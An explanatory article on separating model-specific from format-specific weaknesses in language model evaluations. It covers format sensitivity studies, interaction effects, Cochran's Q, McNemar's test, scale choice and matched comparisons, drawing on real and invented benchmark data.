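# Model-specific and format-specific vulnerabilities: how to tell whether a measured weakness belongs to one model or to a design choice

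## What a measured weakness is and why its source matters

In tests of AI language models, a measured weakness is a worse score under stated conditions, meaning more successful attacks, more errors, or fewer safe answers. The conditions always include a model and an input format, which is how the tester presents the content or asks for the answer. For example, a tester can write the same question as plain text or as JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data as labelled fields, and can offer four answer options or none. The tester can also put a document the model needs early or late in a long prompt.

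A score measures a model and a format together. Suppose a team tries the same attacks on six models in three formats, and the attacks succeed most often, on average, in JSON. The same average could result if JSON makes models easier to attack, if one unusual model raises the average, perhaps only when it reads JSON, or if the program that grades the answers misreads JSON.

### Rates, intervals and p-values

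The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal, such as getting instructions that the model should refuse to give. For ordinary questions it is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Some safety tests instead report a safe-answer rate, the share of answers that a grader (a person, a program or another model) accepts as safe. Differences between two such rates are given in percentage points ("points"), so a rise from 50% to 60% is ten points, although it is also a 20% increase on the starting value. A rise in accuracy or safe-answer rate is an improvement, but a rise in attack success rate means the model is more vulnerable, so readers need to know the measure to interpret the sign of a difference.

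An attack success rate also depends on how successes are counted. An attack that works on one try in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. A tester who counts every try separately can therefore report 10%, while another who counts any success in ten tries reports 65% for the same attack on the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity.

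Smaller choices also affect the measured result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied details such as the chat template (the fixed markup around each turn of a conversation) and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the rate fell to 47%.

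Even with the set-up fixed, a rate from a limited number of attempts is uncertain. For 75 successes in 150 attempts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, which is roughly the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, and the calculation's assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

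Evaluators have to choose which questions the "true rate" covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

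A second invented batch has 150 further attempts, written in JSON, of which 90 succeed. The format gap, a model's score in one format minus its score in another, is ten points. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the format made no difference and every other assumption in the calculation were also correct. Here it is about 0.08, assuming the two batches are independent. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or below, so this one is not. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +21 points, and a 21-point rise in the attack success rate would be serious.

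Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 misreadings of these statistics, including the belief that a p-value above 0.05 demonstrates the absence of an effect. They also stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions at once, so a very small one does not identify which assumption failed. A tiny p-value for the JSON gap therefore does not show that the format is dangerous, because it is just as consistent with a marking program that cannot read JSON.

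### How format sensitivity became known

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy changes with a prompt's layout. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts for the same prompt, varying details such as capitalization, the separator after a field name, and the spacing between fields. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts and took the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The gap reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B, but the median across tasks and models was 7.5 points. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

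In the same work, a layout that helped one model only weakly predicted what would help another. This result is less famous but bears more directly on attribution. In about 14% of layout changes, LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B swapped rank, with the better model ahead by at least two points both before and after the change.

Some of the sensitivity in these results may come from how the answers were scored. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right when the model gave it a higher probability than the other permitted options. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared that kind of rigid scoring with having a second model read and judge the written answer. Much of the sensitivity disappeared when the second model did the scoring. They used other models and mostly other tasks, so we can't tell from their data how much of the 76 points would remain if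 Sclar and colleagues' answers were scored this way.

Two studies from 2026 measure how far models differ from each other in this respect. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put seven question-answering tasks to four models in five formats, 140,000 answers in all. The index for a model *m* on a task *t* is

$$\mathrm{FSI}(m,t)=\max_f A_{m,t,f}-\min_f A_{m,t,f}$$

where *A* is accuracy and *f* runs over the formats. Averaged over the tasks, it was 76.3 points for Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. (The 76 is a coincidence. In 2023 it was the largest swing; here it is one model's average.) The mean over the whole panel, the set of models in the study, is 39 points, which describes none of the four.

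Most of the difference came from answers that the marking program could not read. The JSON format forbade extra markup, but Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its answers with a code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. The program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. This low score is poor evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions, though the extra markup would still be a problem for anyone whose software needs bare JSON. Across all the combinations, after allowing for model, task and format, a ten-point rise in the percentage of readable answers went with a rise of about eight points in accuracy.

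The panel is small and its models date from 2024. The steadiest model is also by far the largest, so size may explain some of the contrast. Mehta capped answers at 24 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which left little room for reasoning in the one format that asks for it before the answer.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models and a wider set of changes. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not change the right answer: typos and odd spacing within the text, padding characters around it, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrase. As a check, a judge model examined 2,400 questions with the word-level changes most likely to damage meaning, and found five that had lost necessary information. The table shows how many points accuracy fell from the original question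 to the worst variant in each group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
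| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

These are worst cases within each group, so a typical variant does less damage. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may not apply to other settings. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases, though a swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count.

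Newer models show smaller format effects in some tests, with exceptions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares instructions in plain text with the same instructions in Markdown, a light markup for headings and lists. For four of five models, the difference was mostly small or changed direction as the number of instructions grew. The fifth, Qwen 35B, followed fewer instructions in Markdown at five of the six instruction counts, and was 4.8 points worse at 160 instructions. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked each model for things like the name of a tree, with and without a request for JSON. The JSON answers were more alike on average, but only six models shifted significantly when he tested each one alone.

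### Where a weakness can lie

A bad score can have its source in at least five places.

- One model. Paraphrasing cost GPT-5 5.7 points in *Brittlebench* and cost none of the other seven models more than 1.2.
- A family of models, which share a developer and much of their design. Added context cost the two Llama 3.1 models 5.3 and 14.8 points, and the three Qwen models a point or less.
- A format, or more broadly the form of the input. Word-level changes cost all eight models between 6.5 and 9.4 points.
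- A pairing of model and format. On competition mathematics, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that gpt-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points when software forced its output into XML, another data notation, and gained 2.2 when software forced it into JSON.
- The scoring program. Hua and colleagues found that the accuracy of Gemma-2 on one science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across twelve prompt templates under rigid scoring, and of half a point with a model as judge.

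Statisticians call it an interaction when the format gap differs between models in size or direction. The older gpt-5-nano lost only 1.6 points under the same XML constraint, so it would not be fair to describe gpt-5.4-nano's larger loss as a general problem with XML or a general weakness in mathematics.

A weakness can also have several sources at once. Phi-4 had trouble with JSON only because the model had a habit, the format didn't allow it, and the program was too strict to accept the deviation. Total scores alone will rarely reveal this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, treats prompt format and scoring as decisions that the tester makes. It warns that formatting errors and wrong chat templates can distort results without showing in aggregate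 figures, and it advises testers to read the transcripts.

### Why the answer matters

The source of a weakness determines who has to act. If the flaw is in one model, its developer can repair it, and users can switch to another model in the meantime. If the flaw is in a format, switching models does not help, and everyone who uses the format has to change it or add protection. If the weakness comes from a particular model and format working badly together, changing either one can fix it. If the scoring is wrong, the results need to be rescored, but no model needs to change. Blaming the wrong source leaves the real flaw in place, as when a company gives up JSON because of one weak model but keeps using that model.

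An average over several models can hide large differences between them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how much accuracy models lose when JSON is enforced with a grammar, which is software that blocks any token that would break the format. On 200 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b lost 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3. The average loss across the three models was 10.3 points. A team that relied on this average might drop enforcement for Qwen3-8B, giving up the guarantee of readable output to avoid a loss of only 1.2 points. Testing only Qwen3-8B would also be risky, because the team might then turn on enforcement for Llama-3.1-8B and lose at least a quarter of its correct answers.

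Studies also disagree about which part of the process causes the loss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that asking for JSON did little harm or even helped, and that the grammar caused the loss. Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite in six open-weight models, where the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and the grammar lowered them by a further 1.6. Engineers should work on the enforcing software if the grammar causes the loss, but better enforcement cannot recover most of it if the request is the cause. In that case, Lee and colleagues recommend letting the model answer freely and reformatting the answer in a second step.

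Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off. Lee and colleagues found that it lost 9.1 points on competition mathematics when asked for JSON, and 15.6 with the grammar added. A quirk of that model cannot explain why the two studies got different results for it. One study used harder problems, and the prompts and software may also have differed.

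## Model effects, format effects and interactions

An analyst can split every score in a table with a row for each model and a column for each format exactly into a part for the model, a part for the format and a part for the pairing. In an invented example, a team makes 200 attack attempts on each of six models in plain text and 200 more on each in JSON.

| Model | Successes in plain text | Successes in JSON | Format gap (points) |
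|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (10%) | 24 (12%) | +2 |
| B | 40 (20%) | 38 (19%) | −1 |
| C | 30 (15%) | 32 (16%) | +1 |
| D | 60 (30%) | 62 (31%) | +1 |
| E | 50 (25%) | 46 (23%) | −2 |
| F | 24 (12%) | 144 (72%) | +60 |
| All six | 224 (18.7%) | 346 (28.8%) | +10.2 |

The pooled gap (the format gap averaged over the panel) is 10.2 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. But no model's gap falls in that range. Five of the six models have gaps within 2 points of zero, and the sixth has a gap of 60 points.

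### The three parts of a score

Write $s_{m,f}$ for the success rate of attacks on model *m* in format *f*. Then

$$s_{m,f}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_f+\gamma_{m,f}$$

- The overall level, $\mu$, is the average of all twelve rates, here 23.75%.
- The model term, $\alpha_m$, is the model's own average over the formats, minus the overall level. Model F averages 42%, so its term is +18.25 points.
- The format term, $\beta_f$, is the format's average over the models, minus the overall level. It is +5.08 for JSON and −5.08 for plain text, and the distance between the two is the pooled gap.
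- The model-by-format term, $\gamma_{m,f}$, is whatever remains. For model F in JSON it is 72 − 23.75 − 18.25 − 5.08, or +24.92 points.

There is a model effect if any model term is nonzero, a format effect if any format term is nonzero, and an interaction if any model-by-format term is nonzero. These definitions apply to the true rates. Measured rates are also affected by chance, so the terms calculated from them will almost never be exactly zero, and an analyst needs a test to judge whether they are larger than chance alone would produce.

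The terms are easy to misread because each one is relative to an average, and model F has moved all the averages. Attacks on F in plain text succeed only 12% of the time, a lower rate than for any model except A, but F's model term is the highest in the panel, which makes it look like the weakest model in general. JSON hardly changed the results of the other five models, but their model-by-format terms in JSON are between −4 and −6 points, which could be misread as protection. The format term is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from F.

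Comparing the gaps directly avoids this. F's gap minus A's gap is 60 − 2 = 58 points, regardless of the other four models' results. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), written for medical researchers, defines interaction as this same difference of differences, $p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}$. With F and JSON as the two factors and A and plain text as the baseline, this gives 72 − 12 − 12 + 10 = 58.

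### Testing whether the gaps agree

Medical statisticians often need to know whether several trials of one treatment found the same effect, and their usual test, Cochran's Q, works equally well on format gaps. As *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* explains, it adds up the squared distances of the separate results from their weighted average:

$$Q=\sum_m w_m\,(g_m-\bar g)^2$$

Here $g_m$ is a model's gap, $\bar g$ is the weighted average gap and $w_m$ is the weight. The calculation has four steps.

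1. Find the variance of each gap, a measure of how much it would move by chance if the team repeated the test. For model A it is 0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200 = 0.00098. The square root, about 3.1 points, is the standard error.
2. Give each model a weight of one divided by its variance, so that precise gaps count for more. The weights run from 472 for D to 1,022 for A.
3. Take the weighted average of the gaps, which is 9.9 points.
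4. Square each gap's distance from 9.9 points (as a proportion, 0.099), multiply by the weight, and add up the results.

Model F contributes 163 to Q and the other five models between 4 and 8 each, for a total of about 195. If all six true gaps were equal, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of models), so it would average 5 and exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty. A value of 195 leaves no serious doubt that the gaps differ.

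Q alone doesn't identify the model responsible. The separate contributions point to F, and repeating the analysis without F is an obvious next check. The formula also assumes that the trials in the two formats are independent. (A different test, for matched yes-or-no results, is also known as Cochran's Q, so it is worth checking which one a paper means.)

A small Q is much less informative than a large one. Suppose attacks on F had succeeded 44 times in JSON instead of 144, a gap of ten points. Q would then be about 6.2, with a p-value near 0.29, even though F's true gap might well be several times any other model's. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns that the test has low power when studies are few or small, so it often misses real differences.

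Some analysts test each model separately and compare which results are significant, which Cochrane calls a mistake. In the altered example, F's ten-point gap is significant by itself (p = 0.007) and the other five are not, yet the Q test shows no significant disagreement among the six. One gap can be significant at the 0.05 level and another not, without good evidence that the two differ. Likewise, the six significant results in Parikh's separate tests of 44 models do not establish that those six models react to JSON differently from the other 38.

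### A real model F

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Netanel Eliav asked five models to write short essays while following 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 instructions at once. Every prompt included the same five instructions, two of which set the exact closing sentence and the number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked whether the essays followed each instruction. Eliav wrote the instructions in Markdown, plain text, flowing prose or a table, and collected 40 essays from each model for every combination of format and instruction count.

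The figures below give the change from plain text, in points, in the share of instructions that each model followed.

| Model | Prose, 40 instructions | Prose, 80 instructions | Table, 80 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −18.1 | −10.7 | −15.0 |
| Qwen 27B | +0.8 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | +0.8 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
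| Average | −3.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |

With 40 or more instructions, Gemini Flash was the only model whose scores collapsed in prose and tables. On average, leaving plain text lowered scores by two to four points, but that figure would be wrong for Gemini Flash and for nearly all the other entries. Comparing only Markdown with plain text would have missed the problem.

Eliav found that many of the affected transcripts contained no essay. In these, the visible answer held only the end of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules, which should have stayed in its hidden reasoning. Eliav therefore scored the collapse as a real failure rather than treating it as a marking error.

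This is good evidence of an interaction, though weaker than the thousands of instructions checked would suggest. A response with no essay can fail many instructions at once, so the 40 essays per combination are a better guide to the sample size. Eliav also did not find the root cause. The paper does not rule out a narrow fault in how this model's reasoning is handled, in which case a software update could remove the collapse without any change to the format.

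Gemini Flash was the only model that failed in prose and tables, but it otherwise performed well. Given 40 instructions, it followed all of them in 31.2% of its essays, averaged over all formats, compared with 23.8% for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer who looked only at model averages would have chosen Gemini Flash without seeing this weakness.

### Differences in size and differences in direction

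White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, separate two kinds of interaction. In a quantitative interaction, the effect has the same direction in every group but differs in size. In a qualitative interaction, something that helps one group is useless or harmful to another. Cochrane uses "qualitative interaction" only for effects that reverse direction, which is the more useful sense here.

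Anyone choosing a format needs to know whether its effect differs between models in size or in direction. If JSON raises the attack success rate by 5 points for one model and 40 for another, plain text is safer for both, and only the size of the benefit differs. If JSON raises the rate for one model and lowers it for another, no single format is safest for both. Averaging across models is least useful in this second case because the opposite effects offset each other.

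Eliav found that moving the instructions from the system message to the user's message helped some models and hurt others. At 160 instructions, the move helped Claude Haiku by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B by 5.1, but hurt Gemini Flash by 8.7 points and Qwen 27B by 1.8. It made no detectable difference to Claude Sonnet 5. The four detectable effects average +0.3 points, which would suggest that placement hardly matters, although for three of the models it matters more than most of the format changes in the study.

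An average across models can also stay consistent across formats when one model's response reverses. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measures how negative or positive material in a prompt shifts a model's later choices. Averaged over five open-weight models, negative material made the choices more cautious in all six prompt formats, but for one of the five, Gemma, the average response to it changed direction between some formats.

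Opposite signs alone do not establish a reversal. In the invented panel, B and E have gaps of −1 and −2 points, and F has a gap of +60. The standard errors for B and E are about 4 points, so their true gaps could easily be zero or slightly positive. The data show that F's gap is much larger than the other two, but they don't show that JSON protects any model.

### Percentages and log-odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units. Suppose JSON raises the attack success rate from 10% to 20% on one model and from 50% to 60% on another. Both increases are ten percentage points, so there is no interaction in those units.

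Many analysts work with log-odds instead, because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no results, uses them. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first model's rise from 10% to 20% multiplies its odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to its log-odds. The second model's rise from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by only 1.5 and adds 0.41. In log-odds, the format therefore affects the first model twice as strongly as the second. For the effects to be equal in log-odds, the second model would have to rise from 50% to about 69%, which is 19 percentage points compared with the first model's 10.

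VanderWeele and Knol give a medical example in which the interaction runs in opposite directions on the difference and ratio scales. Smoking raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.95% in people without asbestos exposure, and from 0.67% to 4.50% in people with it. In percentage points, smoking raised the risk far more in the exposed group, but it multiplied their risk by only 6.7, compared with 8.6 in the unexposed group. VanderWeele and Knol also report that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact in differences, in ratios or in both. Finding an interaction on some scale is therefore not very interesting, because models nearly always differ in their overall scores, and any real format effect will then produce one.

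The choice of scale can also determine whether a test for interaction is significant. White and Elbourne reanalysed a British trial of ultrasound for babies with suspected hip problems. Ultrasound cut the proportion of babies who went on to have treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors had strong suspicions, and from 32% to 28% when they had moderate suspicions. The test for interaction gave p = 0.14 when they compared risk ratios, and p < 0.001 when they compared either odds ratios or differences in risk. None of these results is an error, because each test checks whether a different measure of ultrasound's effect varies between the two groups.

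White and Elbourne advise researchers to choose the scale before seeing the data, and to prefer the one on which they expect the groups to agree. VanderWeele and Knol put more weight on plain differences, because these show how many cases are affected. That argument applies well to attacks, since an increase of ten percentage points means 100 more successes in every 1,000 attempts, whether the success rate started at 10% or 50%. VanderWeele and Knol also suggest checking both scales, which takes almost no extra work.

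Some interactions remain when results are converted from percentages to log-odds. Log-odds always rise when the percentage rises, so a gap keeps its sign, and a true reversal in percentage points is also a reversal in log-odds. Model F's anomaly is a difference in size, which a change of scale could in principle remove, but it is too large for that here. Q falls from 195 to about 101 when recalculated in log-odds, still far above 11.1, a value it would rarely exceed by chance.

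### Floors and ceilings

A score can't rise above 100% or fall below zero, so a real interaction may not show up near those limits. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports an example. Two models each judged forty flawed mechanical designs in two answer formats, and together they rejected 79 out of 80 in one format and all 80 in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a format effect only if, among other conditions, the difference was at least 20 points, but the largest possible improvement on 79 rejections was 1.25 points. When the prompt included a neutral note, the same change of format added four rejections for Claude Opus 5 on beams (not a significant gain), but reduced rejections on disks for both Opus 5 and GPT-6-Luna.

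Eliav's study also has a floor effect. Its main measure is the share of essays that obey every instruction. At 80 instructions, this was zero for three models and below 2% for the other two in every format, so it shows no special problem for Gemini Flash with prose or tables. The share of individual instructions followed was well above the floor and shows the losses of 10.7 and 15 points.

A second experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale* tested how well the models could find facts in long documents about an invented world. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model scored between 98% and 100% in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku found only 38.3% of the facts in plain text, compared with 82% to 87% in the other three formats. The questions on the shorter documents were too easy to show whether Haiku was already worse at reading plain text. To compare format gaps, a tester needs tasks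 on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

An apparent interaction can also arise because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a format halves the attack success rate on every model, a model that starts at 40% loses 20 percentage points and a model that starts at 2% loses one. Comparing log-odds instead often helps, but not when a model has 0 or 200 successes out of 200, because the measured log-odds are then infinite.

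### When no single model stands out

In the invented panel and in Eliav's essays, one model is visibly different. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, found a less obvious case, in which the models are spread out but the average doesn't show it. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. They split the scores with an equation like the one above, replacing format with language and adding a term for the benchmark. They then added interaction terms and calculated how much of the total variation in scores each accounted for.

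On knowledge questions, the model terms accounted for 66.7% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. On reasoning tasks, the model terms accounted for only 12.7%, while the pairing of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3%. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading. That seems right, because a model's score on a particular benchmark typically differed from its own average by about 12 points, twice the typical difference between a model and the panel.

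An average effect can hide differences between models. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens for a model, and many tokenizers cut words in some languages into more pieces than words in others. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested whether more pieces per word meant lower scores. For reasoning tasks, the pooled estimate was a loss of 5.1 points for each standard deviation of extra pieces, with a 90% interval from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.7. Because that interval just includes zero, an analyst who saw only the pooled estimate could have dismissed the tokenizer as unimportant. When Uppadhyay and colleagues allowed each model its own effect, these effects typically differed from the pooled one by about 6 points, and the differences accounted for 12.1% of all the variation in reasoning scores.

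Uppadhyay and colleagues describe this as opposing effects that cancel to zero, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. An average loss of 5.1 points with a typical spread of 6 implies that most models lose something, some lose a lot, and perhaps one in five gains. That looks more like harm that varies widely between models than like cancellation, although the pooled estimate is too uncertain to rule cancellation out. Seven is also a small number of models for estimating a spread, even in an analysis that treats them as a sample from a larger population.

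Their data could not support a term for the full combination of model, benchmark and language, because they had only one score for each combination and could not separate a real effect of the combination from noise. A format study that records a single score per model and format has the same problem with its model-by-format terms, unless it also reports the number of trials behind each score. The invented panel has 200 trials behind every rate, so Q can compare the differences between gaps with those expected by chance.

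## Changing the format while holding everything else fixed

A team that has measured a format gap still has to check that only the format changed. In a matched comparison, a model receives the same items with the same content in both formats, the same method scores the answers, and the analyst compares the two results for each item. Some format changes come close to a matched comparison without further adjustment, such as moving an identical attack from one part of the prompt to another. Others also change the task, such as replacing a multiple-choice question with an open one. Requesting JSON falls between these cases, and since 2024 researchers have disagreed about how much of the resulting drop in performance comes from JSON itself.

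### Comparing results item by item

In the first section's invented example, attacks succeeded 75 times out of 150 in plain text and 90 times out of 150 in JSON. Treating these as two independent batches gave a p-value of about 0.08. Suppose instead that the team had used the same 150 attacks in both formats, with these results.

| | Succeeds in JSON | Fails in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in plain text** | 70 | 5 |
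| **Fails in plain text** | 20 | 55 |

McNemar's test, the usual test for matched yes-or-no results, ignores the pairs that agree and counts the two kinds that disagree, according to the university guide *McNemar's Test*. Here 125 attacks had the same result in both formats, 20 worked only in JSON, and 5 worked only in plain text. If the format made no difference, each of the 25 attacks that disagreed would be equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then be about 0.004. The gap is still ten points, but its 95% confidence interval narrows from between −1 and +21 to between about +4 and +16.

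The improvement depends on how similar the results are in the two formats. If success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, about 45 attacks would succeed in both, and the disagreements would split 45 to 30. The p-value would then be about 0.1, no better than with separate batches.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 128 with an ordinary request to reason step by step and 121 with a request for JSON. It solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it. The exact form of McNemar's test gives p = 0.092 for this split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compares several forms of the test and concludes that the exact one is too conservative. It recommends the mid-p form, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p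 = 0.057 here. Thirteen problems with differing results are too few for a firm conclusion with any form of the test.

McNemar's test covers one model at a time. To ask whether gaps differ between models, an analyst can still use Cochran's Q, but the variance of each gap has to reflect the matching. With *n* items, of which *b* and *c* fall in the two disagreeing cells, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}{n^2}$$

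For the invented attacks, this is 0.00104, about a third of the figure for independent batches. Each model's gap therefore gets more weight in Q, so smaller differences between models become detectable.

A changed result on a single item is weak evidence about the format, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries. Lee and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for a structured format, their open-weight models got about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text wrong. Accuracy fell by only about four points, so many other questions must have changed from wrong to right. They sampled one answer per question, with some randomness in word choice, so some of these changes would probably have appeared if they had repeated the free-text condition, and running one format twice shows how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

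### What else changes with the format

*Let Me Speak Freely* (2024) reported that asking for JSON, XML or YAML lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter constraints lowered it further. Will Kurt then ran experiments on the same datasets and found that structured output improved results. Kurt blamed the disagreement on prompts that were not comparable across formats, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

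Fan's ordinary instruction is 82 characters long and asks the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON instruction is 1,774 characters long and asks for a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, a list of known values with their units, potential pitfalls, a check on every step and an alternative method, all before the final answer. If a model does worse with the JSON instruction, the cause might be the JSON format, the length of the instruction or the extra work.

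The extra work also makes answers longer. Most testers limit the number of tokens in an answer, and a limit that is generous for a short solution can cut off a long one before it gets to the result. A tester can avoid this by choosing a limit that hardly any answer reaches in either format.

A format can also change how much a model writes, and the comparison should not hold that length fixed. Lee and colleagues compared roughly 110,000 pairs of answers and found that 71% of the structured answers were shorter than their free-text counterparts, with a median change of −162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most in either direction. If a request for JSON makes a model reason less, the lost reasoning is one of the ways the format causes errors, so comparing only answers of equal length would remove a real effect of the format.

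Poor free-text answers can also distort the gap between formats. One of their models, olmo3.1-32b, seemed to improve on logic puzzles when asked for structured output. But 16% of its free-text responses were guesses with no reasoning. The structured format prevented such guesses by requiring a reasoning field. When those free-text responses were excluded, three of the four apparent improvements vanished or became losses.

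### A prose control for JSON instructions

To separate the effect of JSON from that of the demands that came with it, Fan wrote a third instruction in prose. It asks for nearly the same restatement, known values, plan, worked steps and checks, but lets the model answer in ordinary text. The change from the short instruction to the detailed prose one estimates how much the extra demands hurt performance, and the change from detailed prose to JSON estimates how much the format does.

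The study covers four models and five benchmarks. The effects are largest on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Short instruction | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
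| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 8.0 points with the longer instructions and another 28.2 with JSON, for a total of 36.2. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points at the first step and about 19 at the second. Sonnet lost 0.3 points at each step, well within the variation between runs. An XML version with the same fields lowered the three weaker models' scores about as much as JSON did, so JSON's brackets and quotation marks are unlikely to be the cause. On easier school mathematics, where every model solved at least 90% of the problems with the short instruction, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

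The prose control is a good idea but an imperfect match for the JSON instruction. At 1,280 characters, it is about 500 characters shorter, and it does not require a separate entry for every detail of every step. A plain-text form with the same blanks to fill in would be a closer match.

The 28.2 points also depend heavily on the token limit. Answers could be at most 2,048 tokens long. Of Haiku's 100 JSON answers, 49 hit that limit, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit, most of the loss disappeared.

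| Haiku's instruction and token limit | Problems solved | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON, 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

The remaining loss is 4.7 points, and the longer instructions could account for all of it. The prose control was not run at 8,192 tokens, and its score at 2,048 tokens, 80.7%, is lower than JSON's 84.0% at 8,192. The split into 8.0 and 28.2 points is therefore valid only for a limit of 2,048 tokens. With a larger limit, JSON is unlikely to lower Haiku's score by anything close to 28 points.

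GPT-4o-mini's loss is harder to attribute to the token limit. None of its JSON answers hit the limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens only moved its score from 34% to 36%. This model did worse at mathematics when it filled in the long JSON form.

In another test, each model first solved the problem in free text and then copied the solution into JSON within the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, recovering about 80% of what it had lost in that batch of runs, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering about 87%. Fan takes this as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete when a model has to do both at once.

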